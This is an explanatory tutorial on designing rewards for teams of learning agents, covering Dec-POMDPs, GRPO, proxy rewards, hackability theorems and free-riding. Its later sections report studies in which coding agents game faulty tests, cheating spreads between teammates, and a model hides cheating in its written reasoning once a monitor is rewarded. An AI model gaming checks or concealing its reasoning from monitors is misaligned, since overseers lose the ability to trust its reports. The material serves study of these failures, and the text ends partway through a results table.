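# Designing rewards for teamwork among autonomous agents

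## Agents, rewards and why a team is harder to reward than one agent

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number, called the reward, that its designer has chosen. Reward design means choosing that number so that a higher score reflects a better result. This is hard even with one system, and when several have to work together, the designer must also decide which systems to reward and for what.

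A team of three robots might have to survey ten sites on rough ground before their batteries run out. Each robot is an *agent*, which receives observations (a camera image, its own position, radio messages from teammates) and chooses actions (drive, photograph, transmit). It chooses them according to its *policy*, usually a neural network whose numerical parameters change during training. One run, from departure to flat batteries, is an *episode*. Rewards may arrive along the way, such as one point per surveyed site, or only at the end, when someone inspects the finished map. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over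 random variation in the terrain and in the policy's choices.

The robots do not need to observe the reward. Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the learning algorithm uses rewards to compare policies, while the policies act only on observations. The reward can be removed after training, but the policy keeps the behaviors that the reward produced, including any the designer did not intend.

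### How training changes a policy

REINFORCE is one of the simplest methods. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the robot picks its actions at random according to those probabilities. After the episode, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make each action more probable, in proportion to the return that followed it. The robot usually repeats this process many thousands of times.

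If every return is positive, this procedure pushes every action up, and good actions win only because they get a harder push. That is slow and noisy, so most versions subtract a baseline, such as the average return:

change in parameters = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here G is the return after the action, b is the baseline, α is the step size and h is the agent's history, its record of what it has seen and done. The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable after h. The difference G − b estimates the *advantage* of the action, which is how much better things went than usual. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline can remove much of the noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

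Many algorithms train a second network to predict the baseline. For a language model that second network is typically about as large as the model itself, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a scorer marks each one, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The *group-relative advantage* of answer i is

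Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy step in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so training favors none of them.

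The method has spread to teams. Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found that it was the default in most of the multi-agent papers among them. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a team version in which the group consists of whole-team attempts, the score is the team's return, and every agent's update uses the same advantage. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes a variant that subtracts the group mean from the remaining return at each turn and also gives all agents the same result. Training in *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for teams without a central controller, also applies one advantage to every local decision in an attempt.

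Comparing answers within a group is fair only if they all respond to the same prompt, and *Stronger-MAS* (2025) points out that teamwork breaks this condition. When one agent writes code and another writes tests for it, the tester's prompt contains the coder's program, which differs from one attempt to the next. A low score for the tester may just mean that it got a worse program to test.

### The standard model of a team

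Researchers usually describe a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Markov decision process is a task in which the next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and the action. "Partially observable" means that an agent sees only clues to the situation, and "decentralised" means that several agents each act on their own clues. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box together. Talking takes time away from pushing, so each robot must often act without knowing what the other has just sensed.

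For the survey robots, the model has these parts:

- a fixed set of agents, here three;
- a set of states, each a full description of the world (positions, battery levels, which sites remain), which no robot sees whole;
- a set of actions for each agent, with one action from each making up a *joint action*;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a joint action;
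- a private observation for each agent at each step, with probabilities that depend on the joint action and the new state;
- a reward function R(s, **a**), which gives one number for the state s and joint action **a**, and every agent receives that same number;
- a horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.

Each robot's policy maps that robot's own history to an action. The history is necessary because a robot looking at an empty plain may have to remember the crater it passed an hour ago. The three policies together form a joint policy, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return.

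Finding the best joint policy is hard because the number of possible policies grows very quickly. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations, and the task lasts four steps. Each agent can then face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different histories, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible deterministic policies for one agent and about a billion for a pair. With a fifth step, the pair has more than four billion billion. Bernstein and colleagues proved that for two or more agents, no algorithm can solve all such problems exactly in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size). The worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the robots could share everything they saw instantly and without penalty, they would amount to a single agent controlling all three. That agent would still face a very large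 set of joint actions, but the worst case would be less hard. Practical training methods look for good joint policies without guaranteeing the best one.

The same model fits language models reasonably well. In the formulation Amato describes, an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete response, the horizon is the limit on turns, and all agents share one reward. The model's assumption of a fixed set of agents fits least well. Zhang notes that the company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 system to choose how many sub-agents to start, up to 100.

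A single shared reward is also an assumption, and a designer may drop it. If agents receive different rewards, their interests can diverge, and the task belongs to the wider family of stochastic games rather than to Dec-POMDPs.

### Four problems under the word "coordination"

When a team of agents performs badly, people tend to call it a failure to coordinate, a term that covers at least four problems. A designer has to measure the right thing, motivate each agent to pursue it, find out which agents contributed, and get the team to discover joint behaviour that is beneficial only once every agent adopts it. These problems need different remedies, and a designer can solve any three without solving the fourth.

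A reward can measure the wrong thing even when there is only one agent. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of warehouse robots that assemble furniture and earn points for picking up screws. After the engineer spends weeks tuning, the robots pick up and drop the same screw again and again. Survey robots that earn a point per photograph could similarly circle the nearest site, photographing it repeatedly. This could happen even if all three robots pursue the same total, the log shows who took each picture, and the robots have worked out how to take turns at the site. Their total would rise while the other nine sites remained unphotographed.

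Suppose the designer now counts distinct, properly surveyed sites, but rewards each robot only for the sites it surveys itself. The team might do best if one robot stayed on a ridge and relayed radio signals for the other two. The designer can see exactly what the relay contributes, and the robots may have tried it often enough to know that it works, but the robot on the ridge gets no reward for being there. This is a failure of motivation. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, illustrate it with footballers who receive a bonus for each goal they score. These players still want their team to win, but their teammates can no longer count on them to pass.

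Giving all three robots the team's total as their reward removes that conflict but makes it hard to credit each robot for its own work. Say the team usually surveys five sites and today surveys eight: one robot did five, another did three, and the last did nothing. The advantage is +3 for all of them, so the update makes idling more likely too. Over enough episodes the error should average out, because idleness will also coincide with bad days and the team does worse with an idle robot than with a busy one. But every extra teammate adds noise to the signal that each robot learns from, and training time is limited. Du and colleagues trace the "lazy agent" problem to this difficulty: agents that cannot work out their own contribution to a shared reward may grow complacent. The idle robot here has no selfish reason to idle, although its behaviour looks like free-riding, which means contributing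 little while collecting the team's reward. It would get more reward by working but has not had a clear enough signal to learn this. One family of remedies, difference rewards, gives each agent the difference between the team's result and what the result would have been without that agent's contribution.

Discovery can fail even when the measure and the credit are right. Suppose one site lies in a deep crater, and a robot can survey it only while a teammate stays on the rim to keep up the radio link. A robot that waits on the rim alone wastes battery, and one that descends alone loses contact. If each robot tries its half of the manoeuvre at the right moment one time in fifty, independently of the other, the two halves coincide once in 2,500 attempts. A manoeuvre that needed three robots would succeed once in 125,000. Training strengthens behaviour that has occurred and scored well, so even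 a perfect measure with perfect credit does not help robots learn a manoeuvre they have never performed. *MAPoRL* (2025) describes a simple version of this situation for language models. In each turn an agent either collaborates or works independently, and it gets the full reward for collaborating only when the agents' combined effort reaches a threshold that depends on the question. Du and colleagues conclude that agents would have to coordinate their exploration too, instead of each adding its own random variation.

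A designer can make discovery easier by shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards, such as a point for reaching the rim. But agents can pursue each added reward for its own sake, which is how the robots with the screw went wrong. Shaping can therefore bring back the measurement problem, just as the team reward addressed motivation but made credit harder to assign.

Textbooks usually divide the subject differently. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), for example, lists the main challenges as non-stationarity, equilibrium selection, credit assignment and scaling to many agents. These challenges face a learning algorithm that already has a reward. Someone writing the reward also needs to ask whether it measures the right thing and which agents should receive it.

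### Teammates as moving targets

One item on that textbook list, non-stationarity, complicates all four problems. For any one robot, its teammates are part of the environment, like the slopes and the weather. If their policies stayed fixed, the robot would face an ordinary one-agent task, though a partially observable one. But its teammates are learning too. A robot may learn to head north because the others go south, which is correct until one of them starts going north. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that this is called the "moving target problem" and treats it as what distinguishes multi-agent learning from single-agent learning.

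An agent's advantage is always an estimate of how good an action is alongside its current teammates, so old experience becomes misleading as those teammates change. Teammates also try random actions as they learn, and an agent has a hard time telling the effects of these from bad luck in the environment. Su and colleagues warn that a reward that produces cooperation early in training may produce defection later, once the other agents' policies have shifted. Du and colleagues, however, cite an argument by Leibo and others that the changes a growing population brings can, under certain conditions, push agents out of mediocre habits they would otherwise never leave.

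One fix is to let the agents learn in turns, while the others keep their policies fixed. Amato notes that repeating this leads to a local optimum, but the agents need some way of agreeing whose turn it is. Agents that all learn at once with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE still converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions. It is not yet known what would guarantee convergence for simple independent versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. A local optimum may also be a poor solution. For example, three robots that each survey the sites nearest to them and never try the crater could be at a local optimum. Amato knows of no learning algorithm for partially observable teams that is certain to find the best joint policy.

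## Choosing a measure of team success

Designers can rarely measure teamwork directly, so they usually reward something that teamwork should produce, such as soups served, sites surveyed or tests passed. Researchers call this a *proxy reward*, and a team can often increase it without working together.

Overcooked is a cooking game in which two players carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested agents from four training methods in this game. They counted how often one player's action set up an action by the other, for example by leaving an onion on the counter for the partner to collect. A hand-over counted as constructive only if the onion ended up in a finished soup and the players had not passed it back and forth. In a kitchen where either player could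 do the whole job alone, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself. Pairs from two of the methods both earned a reward of 120, but one averaged 10.23 constructive hand-overs and the other 1.82.

The difference can matter even when soup is the only goal. The agent with 1.82 hand-overs earned nothing in the same kitchen when its partner was a script that put onions on the counter and relied on the other player to fetch them. Reward was a much better guide to cooperation in a second kitchen, whose layout forced the players to pass things to each other. In games with human partners, the correlation between reward and constructive hand-overs was 0.81 in that kitchen and 0.19 in the open one. So a team result is a reasonable measure of teamwork when the task requires teamwork, but a poor one when a capable agent can manage alone.

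### Average speed on a merging road

The Overcooked team still served the soup, but a reasonable-looking proxy can also damage the goal itself, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed in 2022. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars drove among a larger number of simulated human drivers on a highway with an on-ramp. The goal was to keep everyone's commute short, but the policy controlling the autonomous cars received a reward for the average speed of traffic. The researchers varied the policy's capability by changing the size of its network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training, and they compared the proxy with the goal.

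Average speed is a sensible measure to choose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) returns to the same traffic task and finds that higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes when the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do.

Average speed stopped being a good measure of success once training pushed hard on it. Smaller neural networks let the cars merge, but larger ones learned to block the ramp with stopped autonomous cars so that traffic already on the highway never had to slow down for merging cars. This raised the average speed but left drivers waiting on the ramp.

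Blocking the ramp can raise the average speed, as some invented numbers show. Suppose twelve cars are on the highway and three are on the ramp. If the three merge, everyone slows to 20 metres per second, for an average of 20. If the ramp is blocked, the twelve travel at 30 and the three stay at zero, for an average of 24. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, and faster cars can make up for that. But its commute time has no upper limit, so it can keep raising the average commute time for as long as it is stuck.

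The autonomous cars coordinated well when they blocked the ramp, but the measure they were optimising was bad. A single policy controlled them all, so neither conflicting interests nor a failure to find a joint manoeuvre explains the result. In some of the experiments, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly beyond a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. A designer who had tested the proxy on a small network would have seen nothing wrong with it. Optimising the proxy led to this kind of failure in five of the nine settings in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's work, according to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

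Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of *reward hacking* on cases like this one. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the goal under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leads to a worse result on the goal than the base policy did. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy, and they recommend applying it to the situations the new policy brings about as well as to its individual actions. Because braking is an ordinary action, a penalty on unusual actions may be small even when braking leaves a ramp full of cars that never move, but a penalty on unusual situations would cover that outcome. The penalty improved the true reward in all the environments they tested. It requires a base policy worth staying close to, which the designer of a new kind of team may not have.

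### Teams trained since then

Several of the 2025 and 2026 studies below test parts of the traffic design, but none repeats the whole design with a team of language models trained together.

In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained simulated teams to divide up tasks scattered over a grid. When two agents chose the same task, the nearer one kept it and the other lost a turn. In 121 of 276 pairwise comparisons of training methods, the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those, one team lost at least twice as many turns to forced idling as the other, and in 31, one team had at least twice as many clashes over tasks. The teams' returns gave almost no information about how well they divided the work, even though they were not exploiting anything.

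A team measure can fail to stop one language model in a team from dropping out. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a trained pair in which one model plans and the other carries out the reasoning. The reasoning model often produced blanks at intermediate steps and left the work to the planner. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, went from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it. This difference of three problems is too small to show that training did harm, but training clearly did not improve the score.

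True proxy gaming appears in coding teams, where the proxy is usually a set of automated tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) teamed agents that had learned to exploit their tests during reinforcement learning with agents that had not. The behaviour spread through shared code and memory, even from small open models to stronger commercial ones. Coordinating agents sometimes favoured agents that cheated, without cheating themselves, presumably because the cheating agents' work looked good when it passed its tests.

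Agents can exploit a flawed measure of success even without being trained on it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave released models programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When this sentence was added to the instructions for single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

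Being in a team mattered more in later rounds. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still went on to cheat. Models varied a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. All the tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. But the results show that a team can treat the acceptance test as the goal even when its instructions say otherwise.

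### When a proxy is safe to optimise

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues give a strict definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A proxy and a goal are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_goal(π) < J_goal(π′)

If a proxy ranks two policies in the opposite order from the goal, a learner could improve its score while getting worse at the goal. A proxy is *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

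One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | Goal return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the attic first, although the owner ranks it last. Now suppose the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen. This is safe as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Any policy that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the kitchen alone is not worth enough to the owner to outweigh that gain.

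Counting everything equally carries a similar risk. If three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 per room never reverses the true order. If the last room is worth 3, the reward is higher for the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for the last one alone. A designer who counts surveyed sites likewise assumes that no single site is worth more than two others.

The main theorem shows that these safe cases are fragile. If the available policies include at least one policy together with every slight variation on it, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the goal does, or if the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. In the kitchen example, the proxy stops being safe if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time has an expected return of 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal, while cleaning only the kitchen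 every time has a proxy return of 0 and a goal return of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

The general proof treats a policy's return as a weighted sum, in which each combination of state and action contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy reaches it, with later visits discounted. In the space of these discounted visit counts, every reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. If the proxy and the goal have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other, and that change is always available when policies can vary freely. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

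The theorem covers neural-network policies because training adjusts their action probabilities by small amounts. Skalse and colleagues studied a single agent that sees the full state, but their argument also applies to one member of a team with full information, as long as its teammates' policies stay fixed.

With a finite list of policies, a safe proxy that differs from the goal is guaranteed to exist unless the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this exception to correct the earlier result.

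The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never encounter the only reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition arguably too strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that it rules out practically every proxy anyone would use. The theorem rules out a simplified measure that is safe however hard one optimises it, though it does not show that a given team will game its reward. Designers are therefore left with limiting the search, for instance by staying near a trusted policy, and watching for trouble.

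### Taking turns, and other things a state cannot express

A well-designed reward could express the goals discussed so far, but some goals cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward. Most rewards are *Markov*, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action, as in the standard team model. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of events that policies produce. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

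Taking turns is one such task. Suppose two robots, A and B, look after a station that needs one of them on duty by day and the other at night, and either may take the day shift. The state records only whether it is day or night, so the designer must choose four rewards: one each for A by day, B by day, A at night and B at night.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 when A is on duty by day and 1 when B is on duty at night. Then "A by day, B at night" earns 2, but the opposite split, which is just as acceptable, earns 0, and leaving one robot on duty around the clock earns 1. Changing the numbers cannot fix this, because the two acceptable arrangements together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have equal totals, so the acceptable arrangements cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this,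 because it scales both night rewards by the same factor.

Abel and colleagues give the case in abstract form, with an agent that must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They also describe an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In both tasks, the right action depends on a choice made elsewhere. A designer who is willing to make that choice for the team can reward only "A by day, B at night", which makes that split the best one. The limit matters when the agents are supposed to settle the arrangement themselves.

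The designer can solve this problem by adding memory to the night state, so that it also records which robot worked during the day, and giving a reward of 1 whenever a different robot takes over. Both acceptable arrangements then receive 1, and both unacceptable ones receive 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and others later resolved their own counterexample by constructing a richer state.

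The growth in the number of states is a larger problem. Remembering which of three robots worked each of the last four shifts turns every state into 81 states, and the learner may need experience of all of them. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. In a team, the robots also need to remember this history. Each robot may remember its own shifts but not know who covered the others, and a reward that depends on something a robot cannot find out will look like noise to it.

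For small, fully specified tasks, Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that takes the environment and the acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on randomly generated tasks, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some that no reward could express. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them, so a reward that produces turn-taking at one station may need redesigning for the next.

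### Checking a measure before and after training

No theorem can certify a useful proxy, so a designer has to look for its weak points. A sensible start is to write down what the measure omits. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must put too little effort into the qualities left out. A count of properly surveyed sites omits how much each site matters, how accurate the map is between sites, and whether the robots have enough battery left to come home, so a designer can expect the survey robots to neglect these things.

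The next step is to consider how the team could score highly with the least effort, even if it does the task badly. The robots might survey the easy sites to the lowest standard that passes inspection, then run their batteries flat. A bonus for passing the ball encourages pointless passes, and a bonus for working in parallel encourages an agent to start helpers that do nothing useful.

A team's incentives can depend on the reward's formula as well as on what it counts. If the designer subtracts a penalty for computation from the reward, a team scores higher by giving up immediately than by trying and failing. *s³* (2026), a method for training teams of language models without a central controller, avoids this by multiplying success, scored as 1 or 0, by a factor based on the computation used, so a failure earns zero however little computation it took.

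People will miss some loopholes in a reward, so it helps to train a policy on it and see which ones the policy exploits. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the flawed proxy and then collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a safe reference policy. Where the preferences contradict the proxy, the method learns a correction, mainly by lowering overly high rewards. On benchmarks from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, this required far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

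The last precaution is a second measure that is never used in training. For the robots, a person could re-survey a few randomly chosen sites. For the merging road, someone could record the longest wait on the ramp. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why this is useful. In small grid games, leading models scored well on the reward they could see but badly on a hidden safety objective, a failure that the visible score alone would not have revealed.

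Adding the second measure to the reward sometimes fixes the problem it reveals. Cardei and colleagues penalised clashes over tasks and cut them by between 4% and 22%, depending on the training method, while the return on the task itself changed by less than 0.4%. Biswas and colleagues rewarded constructive hand-overs and got more of them with no obvious drop in soup production. But once a measure is part of the reward, it becomes another proxy and is no longer an independent check, so the designer needs a new measure that stays out of the reward. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and others in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward and optimised strongly, the model went on cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

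The designer also has to read the unrewarded measure alongside the main result, because few blocked movements don't by themselves show good coordination. In one of Cardei and colleagues' simulated warehouses, a team had almost no blocked movements but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while another team was blocked about fourteen times as often and made 2.7. If the check is a language model, it should come from a different family than the agents, since Zhang warns that a verifier related to the policy can drift along with it. The designer should repeat the check whenever the team gets a larger model or a longer training run, because the ramp was open until the networks grew.

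## Paying the team or paying each agent

Once designers have a measure of success, they can give every agent the same team reward or compute an individual reward for each agent from its own results. Agents with individual rewards may skip work that helps only a teammate. Agents with a team reward may free-ride, because an agent that contributes little still receives what the others earned.

A small example shows how selfishness arises. Two agents each hold a piece of information that the other needs. Sending it costs the sender 0.02 in time and computation and raises the partner's result by 0.5. If each agent's reward is its own result, an agent can expect:

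| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Agent withholds | 0.50 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, the agent gets 0.02 more by withholding. The partner faces the same table, so both withhold and get 0, although each could have had 0.48. Mutual withholding is an *equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Reducing the penalty for sending a message does not help, because the agent still gets 0.001 more by withholding if the penalty is 0.001, and gains nothing by sending if there is no penalty.

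Now suppose each agent receives the sum of the two results. Sharing takes 0.02 from that sum and adds 0.5, so it raises each agent's reward by 0.48 whatever the partner does. Both agents therefore share, and each receives 0.96.

### Selfishness over many steps

Game theorists call the first version of this example a social dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two motives for refusing to cooperate, greed and fear. Greed is a motive when an agent earns a higher reward by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it (here 0.50 against 0.48). Fear is a motive when an agent earns more if both refuse than if it alone cooperates (0 against −0.02). The example has both motives, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma.

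In a textbook social dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In a longer task, an agent must also learn how to carry out that choice, and cooperating may be much harder to learn than defecting, or the reverse. To study this, Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents with individual rewards in two grid games.

In the first game, Gathering, agents earned a reward of 1 for each apple they collected, and apples grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting earned no direct reward, but it left all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey. When one caught it, every wolf within a certain distance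 received a reward, which was larger if both were there. The wolves made more joint captures when the bonus for hunting together was larger or the capture area was wider. Some wolves learned to meet before the hunt, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the skill required, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table would not have revealed the difference, because both games can produce Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. A designer who tests individual rewards on agents with small networks and sees no conflict may therefore find that agents with larger ones fight, much as the larger networks on the merging road learned to block the ramp.

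### Why dividing the proceeds weakens effort

The classic analysis of free-riding is an economics paper, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982). It studies teams in which nobody can observe how hard each member works, only the team's total output, so the members' pay has to depend on that output.

Suppose two partners choose effort levels e₁ and e₂. Their output is e₁ + e₂, and they bear private effort costs of e₁²/2 and e₂²/2 respectively. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to output but costs more than the one before. The partnership's surplus, which is output minus both costs, is highest when each partner chooses an effort of 1, because any effort beyond that costs more than it produces. Output is then 2, the costs total 1, and the surplus is 1.

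If the partners split the output equally, partner 1 receives

(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2

Each partner now gets only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each stops at 0.5. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.75. With n partners, each contributes 1/n, so total output stays at 1 however large the team gets, while efficient effort would produce n.

An unequal split does not solve the problem. For a partner to choose an effort of 1, its pay has to rise by a full unit for every unit of output it adds, and one unit of output cannot give two partners a full unit each. This argument covers only pay rules that change smoothly with output, but rules that jump, such as a heavy fine for falling just short of a target, fail too. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in Holmstrom's proof of this. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount ε. Nobody knows who slacked,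 so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. At the efficient level, slacking saves the slacker about ε in effort, so two partners must lose about 2ε between them. But their pay has to add up to the output, which has fallen by only ε.

The solution is to stop paying the partners exactly what they produce. Border describes a rule that pays each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the two-partner example, the bonus could be 0.8 each for reaching an output of 2. If one partner contributes an effort of 1, the other is left with 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by doing the same and at most 0 by slacking. The partners never receive the whole output, and they receive none of it if they miss the target. Holmstrom therefore has a principal, such as an owner, run the scheme, and suggests that firms whose owners are partly separate from the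 workers have an advantage over partnerships. But the bonus does not guarantee effort. If one partner does nothing, the other would have to make an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.8, so it is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing.

Economists have since worked out when these results hold. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that schemes like the bonus do not generally produce efficient effort when members dislike risk. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that a team can almost always share out exactly what it produces and still work efficiently if its output has enough separately measured dimensions. If each member chooses a single effort level, a team of two would need at least three such dimensions, while a team of ten would need only two.

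A designer training AI agents can avoid the theorem's constraint more easily, because rewards are numbers in a training program and don't have to come out of a fixed pot. The designer can reward each agent with the full output. Agent 1 then maximizes e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 by choosing an effort of 1, and agent 2 does the same. The rewards total 4 for an output of 2, but the designer doesn't have to fund the difference.

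The designer can give each agent an average, provided that the average includes the costs. If each of two agents receives half of the output minus half of the total cost, the gain from extra effort and its cost are both halved, so each agent still chooses an effort of 1. Agents again have an incentive to free-ride if the designer divides the benefit but charges each agent its own costs in full, for instance by splitting a success bonus among four language models while billing each one for its own tokens.

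Giving every agent the full result removes the motive to free-ride, but agents may still learn to contribute little because their teammates add noise to the shared reward. The way some training methods average rewards over turns also encourages free-riding.

### A test with language models

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared team and individual rewards in teams of small language models. Each team consisted of four copies of one model, with no leader, assigned roles or turn order. Agents could message one teammate or all of them, and they chose when to read the messages they received. They could not see one another's reasoning.

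The first task resembles the sharing example above. Each of four agents received a private number from 1 to 99, written out in words, and the team had to return all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting four numbers is easy, but each agent first had to send its own number, read the others, keep track of who had sent what and wait until everyone had reported. The agents used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters.

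In the second task, each agent searched its own copy of the same maze for an exit. The maze had 391 rooms and 27 dead ends, one of which was the exit. Searching the whole maze could take 780 moves, usually more than an agent could make within its limit of 8,192 tokens. Any agent could find the exit alone, but the team could search faster by splitting up. For this task, Jha and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-1.7B. They first trained it to imitate scripted explorers, which announced the branch they were taking and reported the branches they had found empty.

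The team reward was

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens the team used / tokens the team was allowed)

Here S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 if none does. A team that succeeds with 40% of its tokens receives 0.9, one that succeeds with all of them receives 0.75, and one that fails receives 0. Eight teams attempted each problem, and the training method compared their rewards to compute each team's group-relative advantage. Every token a team's agents generated, including those in messages, received that team's advantage.

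Jha and colleagues scored each team by its best agent's outcome. Adding up the agents' outcomes would have given larger teams higher rewards and more weight in training simply because they were larger. Averaging would have rewarded each agent for being right itself, which the researchers expected to make agents solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. When only the best outcome counts, an extra agent is useful only if it helps the team succeed. But this choice assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. That is easy in a maze, where an agent either reaches the exit or does not. In the number task, a team with one correct list and three wrong ones got full marks, although a user would not know which list to trust.

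The penalty for using tokens applies only to successful teams, so a failing team gains nothing by giving up early. The penalty depends on the fraction of its token allowance that a team uses, so a small team and a large team that each use half get the same penalty. Since the penalty never exceeds 0.25, any successful team gets a higher reward than any failing one.

For comparison, Jha and colleagues trained teams in which each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct or if it reached the exit itself. In the number task, they also trained a model to imitate the successful teams among its own attempts. They then tested the trained models on 32 new problems per task, six times each:

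| Training | Number task solved | Maze task solved |
|---|---|---|
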